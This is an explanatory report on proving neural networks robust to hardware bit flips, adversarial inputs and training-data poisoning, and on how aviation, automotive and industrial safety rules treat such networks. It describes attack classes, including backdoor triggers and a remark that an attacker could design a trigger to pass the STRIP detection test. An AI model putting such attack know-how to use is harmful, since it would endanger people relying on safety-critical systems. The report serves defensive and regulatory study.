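# Certified robustness of neural networks against hardware faults and malicious data in safety-critical systems

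## What does it mean to certify a neural network against faults and inserted data?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on stored numbers, called weights, that a training procedure works out from examples. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) lists medical devices, self-driving vehicles, power grids and chemical processing among the safety-critical uses of such networks. A wrong output in these settings can injure people, and even a well-designed network can produce one if a memory cell changes its value, someone tampers with a sensor reading, or an attacker has planted examples in the training data.

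Researchers in certified robustness try to prove mathematically, rather than show by testing, that a network's output stays acceptable under disturbances up to a stated size. The field grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ slightly, often imperceptibly, from ordinary ones and make a network give a wrong answer. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard-camera picture in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's reading of a traffic light from red to green. Proofs against small input changes came first, and they supplied most of the tools that researchers now use for proofs against faulty memory and planted data.

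### Where a disturbance can enter

A network is a function f(x, w) of an input x and weights w. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by weights, sums the products, adds a constant and usually applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The commonest such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Two inputs and six weights are enough to follow the arguments by hand:

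- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, 0.5·x1 + x2)
- score = 3·h1 − h2, where a positive score means "act"

For the input x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, the intermediate values are h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 1. The score is 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the decision is "act".

Training is also a function, which *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) writes as M. It takes a model, starting weights and a data set D, and returns trained weights. With the model and starting weights fixed, the deployed network's decision on an input x is f(x, M(D)). A disturbance can affect the input x, the weights, the values computed inside f, or the data set D.

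In the classical case, an input changes. If x2 is 0.65 instead of 0.5, the example network's score drops to −0.1 and its decision reverses.

Weights are stored in memory as bits, and a bit can flip by accident or because of an attack. A weight of 3 is 11 in binary. If the left bit flips to 0, the weight becomes 1 and the score becomes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, even though the input hasn't changed. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2025) uses the term "bit-flip attacks" for changes to the stored weights and for changes to intermediate values while the network is running.

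Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training examples to change the trained model. It happens before the network enters service and can shift all six weights at once. In a backdoor attack, which is one kind of poisoning, the network performs normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, presents a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. A presentation by Vassilev lists the capabilities an attacker may have: control over the training set, the model or the source code, and access to query the system. No proof about f helps against an attacker who controls the source code, because every such proof takes f as given and the attacker can rewrite it.

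### A guarantee for every change in a set

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a property holds for every change in a given set. For the example network, the natural property is that the score stays positive, and a natural set is all changes that move x1 and x2 by at most d each.

The same form applies to changes in memory and training data. Zhang and colleagues' method checks whether an attacker could break the property by flipping up to n bits in each of any m parameters. Sosnin and colleagues consider every data set that can result from adding or removing up to n examples, or from altering up to n examples within set limits. They then bound the weights that training on any of these data sets could produce.

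A certificate differs from a test result because it covers every fault or data change within its stated limits, including those no test has tried. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran an automated attack on an image of a handwritten eight for 200 steps with 10 random restarts, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network still classified it as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify it as a two.

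The certified radius is the largest change for which a method delivers the certificate. It is a distance for inputs, a number of bits for memory, and a number of examples for training data. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use "maximal safe radius" for the distance at which the decision actually begins to fail. If the method is correct, the certified radius never exceeds the maximal safe radius, but it may be smaller, sometimes by a lot.

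Most certificates are local, meaning that they cover only changes around a single input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies at a given radius. The measure includes correctness because such a certificate guarantees only that the decision stays the same, and a wrong decision can be very stable. Certified accuracy is often modest. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Gowal and colleagues set a record in 2018 by cutting the share of images that were misclassified or uncertified from 78.22% to 67.96% when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of its range. This amounts to a certified accuracy of about 32%.

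### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to obtain a certificate is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre and its half-width. The centre passes through a layer as an ordinary value would, while the half-width is multiplied by the absolute values of the weights, and the biases are left out. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new ends. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

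Let both inputs of the example network move by up to d:

- x1 − x2 has centre 0.5 and half-width d + d = 2d.
- 0.5·x1 + x2 has centre 1 and half-width 0.5d + d = 1.5d.
- As long as d is below 1/4, both intervals lie above zero and ReLU changes nothing.
- The score has centre 0.5 and half-width 3 × 2d + 1.5d = 7.5d.

The score is therefore at least 0.5 − 7.5d, which is positive when d is below 1/15, or about 0.067. No change to the inputs within that radius can reverse the decision.

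The exact limit is somewhat larger. ReLU changes nothing in this region, so the score simplifies to 3(x1 − x2) − (0.5·x1 + x2) = 2.5·x1 − 4·x2. Its smallest value over the permitted inputs is 0.5 − 6.5d, which reaches zero at d = 1/13, or about 0.077.

The gap between 1/15 and 1/13 arises because the lower limit for h1 assumes the smallest possible x1 while the upper limit for h2 assumes the largest, and no single input can have both. Intervals don't record which values depend on the same input. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives an extreme example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1 the intervals give limits of −1 and 1.

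In the example the excess is small, but in deep networks it builds up from layer to layer. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), found that for networks trained in the ordinary way, intervals usually give limits too loose to be useful. Gowal and colleagues addressed this by including the interval limits in the training objective, so that training favoured weights for which the limits are tight.

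Other tools, such as CROWN and DeepPoly, reduce this looseness by bounding each neuron with linear formulas in earlier values instead of fixed numbers, which preserves some of the dependence on shared inputs. These formulas are exact on the example network, so the certificate extends all the way to 1/13. Later work extended both tools from uncertain inputs to uncertain weights. Zhang and colleagues built their bit-flip method on DeepPoly by letting weights range over intervals. Sosnin and colleagues extended CROWN similarly, because uncertain training data makes each weight uncertain.

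### Soundness and completeness

A method is sound if it never certifies something false. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies everything that is true. Interval bound propagation is sound and incomplete, as three values of d show:

| d | Lower limit from intervals | True minimum of the score | Interval result | Is the decision safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.175 | certified | yes |
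| 0.07 | −0.025 | 0.045 | not certified | yes |
| 0.08 | −0.100 | −0.020 | not certified | no |

At 0.08, the input x1 = 0.92, x2 = 0.58 reverses the decision. At 0.07, no input does, but the interval result is the same in both rows, so a failure to certify is not evidence that the decision can be reversed. A complete method distinguishes the two cases.

A method can easily be sound by certifying nothing, or complete by certifying everything. A table in the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024) covers the four combinations of soundness and completeness and describes a method with neither property as "random guessing". Soundness matters far more for safety work, because an unsound method can certify networks that aren't robust, while an incomplete one fails to certify some that are.

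Splitting the problem into cases can turn an incomplete method into a complete one. If we cut the range of x1 in half and run the interval computation on each half, the worse half gives a lower limit of 0.5 − 7d, and the certified radius rises from 1/15 to 1/14, which is enough to certify d = 0.07. Cutting the range into four pieces gives a radius of 2/27, and finer cuts approach 1/13. Li and colleagues describe the more common version, called branch and bound, which splits on the sign of a neuron's input. ReLU outputs zero when the input is negative and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so both cases are linear.

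Complete verification is hard because the number of cases can double with every neuron whose input might fall on either side of zero. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Li and colleagues estimate that complete methods can in practice handle roughly 100,000 neurons in networks trained to be easy to certify, and 10,000 in others. The tools have improved since then. Troxell and colleagues say modern verifiers can handle millions of parameters, though a network has many more parameters than neurons.

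In the field's annual contest, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One benchmark contained 18 questions about image classifiers that the same tool had left open after 1,000 seconds each.

A certifier based on a sound method can still give false guarantees if its code has a bug. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a bug in the part of a published certifier that computes how strongly a network can amplify changes to its input. They rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier to exploit the bug. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on 10,000 test images, but Tobler and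 colleagues constructed adversarial examples within the supposedly safe radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified. To address the problem, they wrote a new certifier and proved its code correct by machine.

The contest's scoring reflects the same worry, since a correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Eight of the 13 tools still had at least one entry under incorrect results, a heading that also covers missing counterexamples. The winner had one such entry, and an early prototype had 955. Judging the tools is hard because nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions. Troxell and colleagues therefore generate questions with known answers, for instance by computing a small network's exact limit and then asking about a radius just below it, which for the example network would be a d slightly under 1/13. They found an implementation bug and several problems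 with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers.

### Random faults and deliberate changes

For random faults, engineers want to know the probability of a dangerous output during an hour of operation. *SANAI* (2026), a scheme for protecting stored weights, therefore models memory as a channel that flips each bit independently with probability p. An attacker, however, looks for the most harmful change available, so only a worst-case guarantee is of much use against one.

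In practice, random and well-chosen bit flips can have very different effects. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), flipping 100 random bits in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, caused no significant loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite a later attack that needed, on average, one well-chosen bit. *SANAI* points to a likely reason. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, potential damage was concentrated in the top 1% of weights, which random flips mostly miss.

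A worst-case certificate can also yield a probability. Suppose that a network occupies one million bits and that each has a one in a billion chance of flipping during a flight. The chance of two or more flips is then about 5 in 10 million. If a certificate covers every single flip, the chance that flips reverse the certified decision is at most that. This calculation assumes that bits flip independently, which would not hold if a particle strike upset several neighbouring bits. A low average failure rate does not yield a worst-case certificate, because there may still be one bit whose flip reverses the decision.

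Probability also appears in some methods of proof, with a different meaning. In the terms of Li and colleagues, a deterministic method never certifies an input that is not robust. A probabilistic method may do so with a small probability α fixed in advance, for example 0.1%. Methods based on random sampling give probabilistic guarantees. Here α is the risk that an unlucky sample produced a false certificate, and it is unrelated to how often the hardware fails.

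### Certificate and approval

Kwiatkowska and Zhang use "certification" for proofs about a network's decisions. In aviation law, it means formal recognition, after an assessment, that a product or organisation complies with the applicable requirements. It is clearer to call the aviation authority's decision an "approval" and keep "certificate" for the proof.

Approval covers a whole system under its real conditions of use, so a certificate can be at most one piece of the evidence. For the example network, the interval certificate shows that input errors below 1/15 cannot reverse one particular decision. The manufacturer still has to show that the sensors are that accurate, that "act" was the right decision, and that the network behaves acceptably on inputs nobody has examined.

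## What must be shown before a neural network is approved for aircraft?

Before anyone writes software for a new aircraft system, the manufacturer works out how each of the system's functions could fail and what would then happen to the aircraft. The worse the outcome, the rarer the failure has to be, and the more evidence the aviation authority expects. Neural networks can go through much of this procedure, but they break the link between a written requirement and the code that fulfils it, and software approval depends on that link.

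### The conventional route to approval

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes four industry standards. ARP4754 covers the development of the whole system, ARP4761 its safety assessment, DO-178 its software, and DO-254 its electronic hardware. Authorities accept compliance with these standards as a way to show that a design meets legal requirements.

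The safety assessment begins with a list of failures. For a system that warns pilots of other aircraft, the list would include a missing warning and a false one. Engineers rate the severity of each failure, which determines how often it may occur and how strictly the manufacturer must develop the parts that could cause it. For large aeroplanes, the European guidance AMC 25.1309 gives the permitted rates below. The letters are assurance levels, which grade the evidence a component needs.

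| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | much smaller safety margins, heavy crew workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D |
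| No safety effect | none | no target | E |

Manufacturers cannot demonstrate the failure rate in the top row by testing. Even if nothing ever failed, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of operation. Engineers instead calculate it by combining the failure rates of individual components.

That calculation leaves software out. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) that safety assessments treat only hardware as failing at random and assign no failure rate to software. Software does the same thing every time, so if it is wrong, someone made a mistake in developing it. EASA therefore examines the development process and accepts that a sufficiently strict one has made such mistakes unlikely enough.

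The strict process in DO-178C, the current version of the software standard, consists largely of tracing requirements to code. Developers break each requirement down into more detailed ones until a programmer can turn them into code. At levels A to C, a reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to the lines that fulfil it.

Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, and at level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can affect its outcome. A statement that no test reaches suggests a missing test or code that no requirement calls for. Testers measure coverage mainly to find such unrequired code.

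### Why tracing and coverage fail for learned weights

The small network from the previous section computes its score as 3·h1 − h2. A reviewer cannot trace the 3 to a particular requirement. Training produced that value because, together with the other weights, it gave good results on the examples. A real network may have millions of such weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret the weights, so there is little to connect a requirement with its implementation.

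Structural coverage also fails, but because it becomes too easy to achieve. Every input passes through every layer, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can give 100% coverage. The example network's code is a loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. For the input x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the first neuron receives −1 and the second receives 1, so this one test runs every statement and both outcomes of the only decision. It would still do so if the 3 in the network were 300. Behaviour that nobody asked for is now in the weights, which structural coverage does not check.

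The convention that software has no failure rate also doesn't fit neural networks. Even if its code is flawless and its weights are exactly as trained, a network will still misread a certain share of images. These errors are repeatable, since the same image always gives the same answer, but they look like random failures to the crew because they occur occasionally and unpredictably.

### Learning assurance

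EASA replaces tracing with learning assurance, which shifts scrutiny from the code to the data and the training procedure. The concept paper defines learning assurance as planned and systematic actions to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the network meets its requirements and has "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Generalisation means performing as well on new inputs as on the examples used in development.

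The steps come from two joint projects between EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe them in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* as a W-shaped process, because they add a second V to the V in which engineers usually draw development, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA attaches numbered objectives to the steps:

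1. **Requirements.** The applicant describes what the system is for and under which conditions the network has to work. These conditions form its operational design domain. Objective DA-03 asks the applicant to "define the set of parameters" that make it up, which for a landing camera might include distance, approach angle, light and visibility.
2. **Data management.** The applicant collects and labels separate data sets for training, validation and testing. It sets requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labelling, and checks the data against them (objectives DM-07 and DM-08).
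3. **Preparing the training.** The applicant chooses the type of network and the measures of performance, and identifies the hardware and software used for training. If it wants credit for the training process itself, it has to qualify those tools as well (LM-03).
4. **Training.** Developers train candidate networks and select one.
5. **Verifying the trained network.** The applicant measures performance on test data that played no part in training, and puts a number on how much worse the network could be on unseen inputs (LM-04).
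6. **Implementation.** Developers convert the network for the computer on the aircraft. They document each conversion and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour (LM-06).
7. **Verifying the implemented network.** The applicant repeats the performance evaluation on the converted network (IMP-06) and checks properties such as execution time and memory use.
8. **Checking the data again.** An independent review confirms that developers used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.

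Certificates could serve as evidence in steps 5 and 7. EASA asks how disturbances affect the training algorithm, the trained network and the network as implemented. It uses "stability" when the inputs are ordinary and "robustness" when they are adverse. A training algorithm is stable if small changes in the training data do not produce a very different network. Data poisoning is a similar problem, except that the poisoner chooses the changes to do as much harm as possible. For the trained and implemented networks, the disturbance is a change in the input, the classical case, where proofs are most advanced.

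The operational design domain partly replaces tracing. Engineers cannot trace a given output to a requirement, but they can check whether the input lay within the conditions for which the developers collected data and tested the network. This helps only if inputs are also checked in flight. EASA expects the system to detect inputs outside the domain and to remain safe when they occur. Detection can be simple with a few numerical inputs, but it is much harder with camera images because the individual pixels of an unfamiliar scene look ordinary. For images, EASA points to separate detectors that check whether an image resembles the training data.

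The agency says it will initially accept only applications in which no part of the machine-learning component is at level A or B, the two most critical levels, citing limited experience and the lack of ways to meet some of the harder objectives. Applicants also may not lower the assurance level of any part inside that component. A network can therefore contribute to a function whose failure would be major, but not to one where the aircraft could be lost if the network is wrong.

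### From error rates to failure rates

EASA wants the safety assessment to include the network's error rate. Objective SA-01 calls for every AI-based system to have a safety assessment that addresses the "specificities introduced by AI/ML usage". Where the assessment is quantitative, the applicant uses the network's measured performance to estimate conservatively how often each failure will occur.

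In the suggested method, the applicant starts with the network's error on the development data and adds the generalisation gap, an upper limit on how much worse the network may do on data it has not seen. The applicant then works out how the rest of the system changes the result, for instance by filtering out isolated mistakes.

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the last step. A neural network misses another aircraft in 1% of camera images, and the gap is at most 0.5 percentage points, so the designer assumes 1.5%. The system processes ten images a second and fails only when the network misses the aircraft six times in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of six in a row would be 0.015⁶, or about 1 in 90 billion. At 36,000 images an hour, the system would fail about once in 2.5 million hours, a rate far below the limit for a major failure.

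But misses are not independent. Low sun that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. Suppose that after one miss, the chance of another is 50%. The probability of six misses in a row is then 0.015 × 0.5⁵, or about 1 in 2,000, and the system fails several times an hour even though the network's average accuracy is unchanged. EASA raises the same concern about duplicated functions and wants applicants to check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors.

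EASA acknowledges that the error rates in its method are averages and that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis remains "challenging". An average can hide part of the operational design domain, such as white aircraft over snow, where the network is wrong half the time. EASA therefore asks applicants to look for regions with high error and deal with them separately, for example by restricting where the system may operate.

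A certificate covers the worst case around one input but not how often such inputs occur, which statistical testing can estimate. A failure rate per flight hour therefore requires both kinds of evidence, unless the proof covers the whole operational design domain.

Engineers assess hardware faults separately. Conventionally, they treat a flipped bit in a stored weight as a memory failure and account for it through the memory's failure rate. That rate measures how often bits flip, but not how a wrong weight affects the network's behavior. For ordinary software, they would work out the effect of a wrong value from the code.

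### Deliberate attacks

EASA covers attacks in three objectives that follow the usual pattern of aviation security. The applicant identifies the information security risks that could affect safety (IS-01), documents how it will reduce them (IS-02), and verifies that the measures work (IS-03). Under the first objective, EASA names data poisoning, evasion (attacks with adversarial examples), and "oracle" attacks, in which someone sends a network many carefully chosen inputs and learns from the outputs how to attack it.

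These objectives require the applicant to reduce the risk to a level that is acceptable under the rules for the product in question. A certified radius could help show that the risk is acceptable, but the objectives do not specify how large the radius should be or how many poisoned examples the network must withstand.

STRIP is the only technique EASA mentions for verifying robustness against poisoning, and it offers no guarantee of this kind. It tests for backdoors by blending an input image with other images and checking how much the network's predictions vary. Blending makes an ordinary image hard to recognise, so the predictions vary, but an image with a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's chosen prediction. An attacker who knows about the test can try to design a trigger that passes it.

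EASA writes that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that the protection of a machine-learning system may lose effectiveness faster than that of other aviation technology. It advises designing systems to fail safely when an unforeseen attack succeeds. The data objectives also give some protection, but they were written with accidental errors in mind, and an attacker can plant examples that are accurate and correctly labelled.

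### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis to carry out a two-year study of whether applicants could meet the harder objectives. They tried methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control instructions, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The final report of this project, *MLEAP*, appeared in May 2024.

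Its main finding about proofs is that, with current technology, most robustness and stability properties can only be verified locally, around individual inputs, except in networks with few inputs. This is because the number of regions to check grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and a method can certify boxes with sides of 0.1, then 100 boxes cover every possible input to the two-input example network. Ten inputs need 10 billion boxes. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs and needs 10^3,072 boxes, a number with 3,073 digits.

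The project compared formal proof with statistical testing and with empirical methods, such as field trials and expert review:

| What the applicant wants to show | Empirical methods | Statistical testing | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | not suitable | suitable | not suitable, algorithm probably too large |
| Stability of the trained or implemented network | possible, with limited confidence | suitable | suitable |
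| Robustness in rare, extreme cases | only for specific catastrophic scenarios | suitable | in combination with statistics |
| Which states the system can reach over time | not suitable | not suitable | suitable |

These entries are the project's advance judgements, not measured results, and at least one may soon be out of date. The certificates of Sosnin and colleagues, also from 2024, show that formal proof about training is possible in some cases. The last row concerns the whole system, for example whether a drone that follows the network's advice can ever come too close to another aircraft. Sampling can't rule that out, because an untested encounter might end in a collision.

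The findings on generalisation matter just as much for approval, because the failure-rate calculation relies on the generalisation gap. The project's computed limits on this gap were precise enough to be informative for networks of moderate size, but inconclusive for deep networks. An applicant with a deep network therefore has no firm value for the gap to use in EASA's method.

MLEAP recommends combining techniques. It also questions how developers use accuracy figures. The target for the damage-detection task was 95%, which leaves open what that figure means to an operator and how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed. If the network misses small dents at random, an inspector may catch them on the next round, but the average would hide a systematic fault such as missing every lightning strike on a dark surface.

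### Collision avoidance, a case suited to proof

Of the three tasks, collision avoidance is the best suited to proof. The ACAS X family of systems uses tables calculated in advance to advise pilots or drones how to avoid another aircraft. Werner and colleagues report that these tables are hard to fit on currently certified avionics hardware. Neural networks can reproduce them in far less memory. Unlike camera networks, these networks have only a handful of inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and a table that supplies the right answer for each entry.

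Networks compress the tables imperfectly. At some entries a network will recommend a different manoeuvre from the table, and the difference may matter. Researchers have responded with a hybrid architecture called Safety Net, which, according to Werner and colleagues, saves memory while ensuring that the compressed data are correct.

Such an assurance is possible because the table is finite. A developer can run the network on every entry, find all the disagreements, and keep the original advice on board for those entries. The combined system then agrees with the table at every entry. This is a proof by exhaustion, so it does not depend on sampling or on how the network was trained. It also restores a form of tracing, since each piece of advice now has a counterpart in a table that engineers have already examined.

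A network that agrees with the table at its entries could still give wrong advice. Aircraft often fly at distances and speeds between those entries, and checking these requires a method that covers whole ranges of inputs, such as the interval computation in the previous section. Comparing the network with the table also assumes that the table's advice is correct. The result applies only to the weights stored when the developer ran the comparison, so it does not protect against a weight changing in flight.

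The approach does not work for most of the tasks for which manufacturers want neural networks, because it requires a table of correct answers. No table lists the correct answer for every possible view of a runway, for example, and if one existed, the network's only benefit would be to use less memory than the table.

### The draft industry standard

EASA's objectives specify what an applicant should show but not how to show it. Werner and colleagues note that developers have no regulatory guidance on which tools and methods to use. Industry is trying to fill that gap with a standard numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, which produced several existing aviation standards, has worked on it since 2019.

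The committee presented its seventh draft to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in August 2025. The slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a first edition that covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. Manufacturers may not use it if the hazard assessment calls for an assurance level above C. For air traffic systems on the ground, which have their own scale, the draft allows software assurance level 2, which EASA excludes for now.

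This edition largely leaves out the two kinds of disturbance that certificates address, hardware faults and malicious data. Information security is out of scope, so the draft doesn't cover deliberate poisoning or manipulated inputs. In July 2025 the committee had only just approved a subgroup on the subject. The draft treats the hardware that a network needs, including sensors, graphics processors and memory, as ordinary hardware that fails at random. Existing hardware standards therefore still apply, but manufacturers have no particular reason to check which flipped bits would change a network's decision.

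The slides also state that a deployed model "is either correct and qualified", with or without known open problems, or incorrect and not qualified. Engineers describe conventional software this way. The description is hard to reconcile with the same slide's statement that safety in machine learning is a matter of performance at thresholds and accepted error, and with EASA's request for failure probabilities.

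Publication of ED-324 has been delayed. In August 2025, after a first SAE ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 and a separate report on information security as drafts, both with a target date of 31 December 2026.

### Issue 03 and the coming European rules

In June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The main change is a wider scope. Issue 02 covered machine learning that assists people or works with them under their supervision. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge; and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or not involved at all during the operation.

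The new issue seems to state more openly that complete verification is out of reach. mefby.vercel.app's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the opening chapters, describes the aim as bounding and managing uncertainty, with the operational design domain as a declared "proxy" for tracing. It also reports a new idea called net safety benefit. If a system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, its required assurance level could drop by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Manufacturers would welcome that, but benefits elsewhere in the operation would justify the reduction, and there would be less evidence about the network itself.

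The concept papers are not binding. EASA applies them through conditions agreed for individual projects, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that several manufacturers have applied for approval on that basis. Binding rules are being developed, partly because the EU's AI Act requires aviation law to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 and sets out general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build these specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

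Neither step was complete in September 2026. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA had not yet issued the second proposal. The terms of reference for the rules, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as their basis, so the first binding requirements will probably resemble the 2024 text more than the 2026 one. EASA also worries that ED-324 may arrive too late to support them.

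### The FAA's approach

The FAA is taking individual applications and learning from them, whereas EASA is writing general guidance before approving applications. Under the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, applicants should work within existing rules wherever possible and begin with functions of low criticality. The roadmap limits initial approvals to "learned" systems, which are fixed before they enter service, as distinct from "learning" systems, which continue to change.

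Collins Aerospace, for example, developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and procedure, and test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA then agreed on how Collins could demonstrate compliance in an "issue paper", a document it uses for novel questions. The agreement covers Collins's neural-network version of this one function and applies to several of the FAA's technical standards.

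Collins chose the function for its low risk. It is at level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. Level D also avoids the worst of the difficulties described above, because DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor tracing to the source code at that level. The project is a precedent for documenting data and training, but it offers much less guidance for a level C network, where both requirements apply and the applicant has to put something in their place.

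The FAA thinks the draft of ED-324 focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished product, a concern that bears directly on the value of proofs. In meetings with industry, it has listed properties that it expects applicants to define and demonstrate for each deployed network. These include the expected error, the behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, and the sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input is disturbed.

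A certificate measures sensitivity. For the example network, a manufacturer could report and prove that moving both inputs by up to 0.05 lowers the score by at most 0.325, without describing how the network was trained. The FAA has not said how much sensitivity it would tolerate, and neither it nor EASA has a fixed number that a certificate must meet. The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

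## What do the rules for cars, railways, machinery and other high-risk products ask?

Most industries outside aviation use functional safety standards for accidents, such as a worn-out sensor or a programming mistake, and separate security standards for attacks. A carmaker handles a flipped bit in a network's weight under ISO 26262 if radiation caused it and under ISO/SAE 21434 if an intruder did, even though the network gives the same wrong answer in both cases. Similarly, a wrong label in the training data is a quality problem if an annotator was careless and a security incident if someone planted it.

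The division exists because engineers can estimate how often accidental failures occur, such as those of a memory chip, and set a limit on their rate, but nobody can give a meaningful number of attacks per hour. Safety standards therefore contain numerical targets, while security standards mostly contain procedures.

### Accidental failures

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries have derived their own standards from it. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. If a function operates continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and SIL 4 fewer than one in 100 million. As in aviation, these rates apply to random hardware failures, and developers deal with software mistakes by following a strict process.

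For that process, the standard's second edition (2010) lists techniques and rates them for each level. It rates formal proof, a verification technique, as "highly recommended" at SIL 4, so a developer who leaves it out has to justify the omission. No other general safety standard comes closer to requiring a proof. But such a proof shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody has a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. The same edition advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. That entry covers software that works around faults during operation, although engineers have often read it as a warning against learned components in general.

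ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Engineers score each hazard on severity (up to 3), how often the driving situation occurs (up to 4) and how hard it is for the driver to keep control (up to 3). A total of 10 gives the highest automotive safety integrity level, ASIL D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Sudden loss of steering on a motorway scores 10.

The hardware then has to meet three targets. Failure rates are in FIT, the number of failures expected in a billion hours of operation.

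| Hardware target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Rate of dangerous random failures | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

The first metric is the share of the total failure rate that comes from faults that cannot cause the hazard directly, either because they are harmless or because a safety mechanism catches them. The second is the share of these faults that someone would notice, or that would do no harm even in combination with a second fault. An undetected failure of the memory's error checker, for example, lowers this share. All three targets are required at level D, but some of the values for B and C are only recommended.

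Suppose the only hardware considered is a memory chip that holds a network's weights and has a failure rate of 400 FIT. At ASIL D, no more than 1% of that, or 4 FIT, may lead directly to the hazard. An error-correcting code that catches 98% of the faults lets 8 FIT through, so the design exceeds the limit. A certificate could help the manufacturer show that half of the uncaught faults never produce a dangerous output. That would leave only 4 FIT, and the design would meet the limit.

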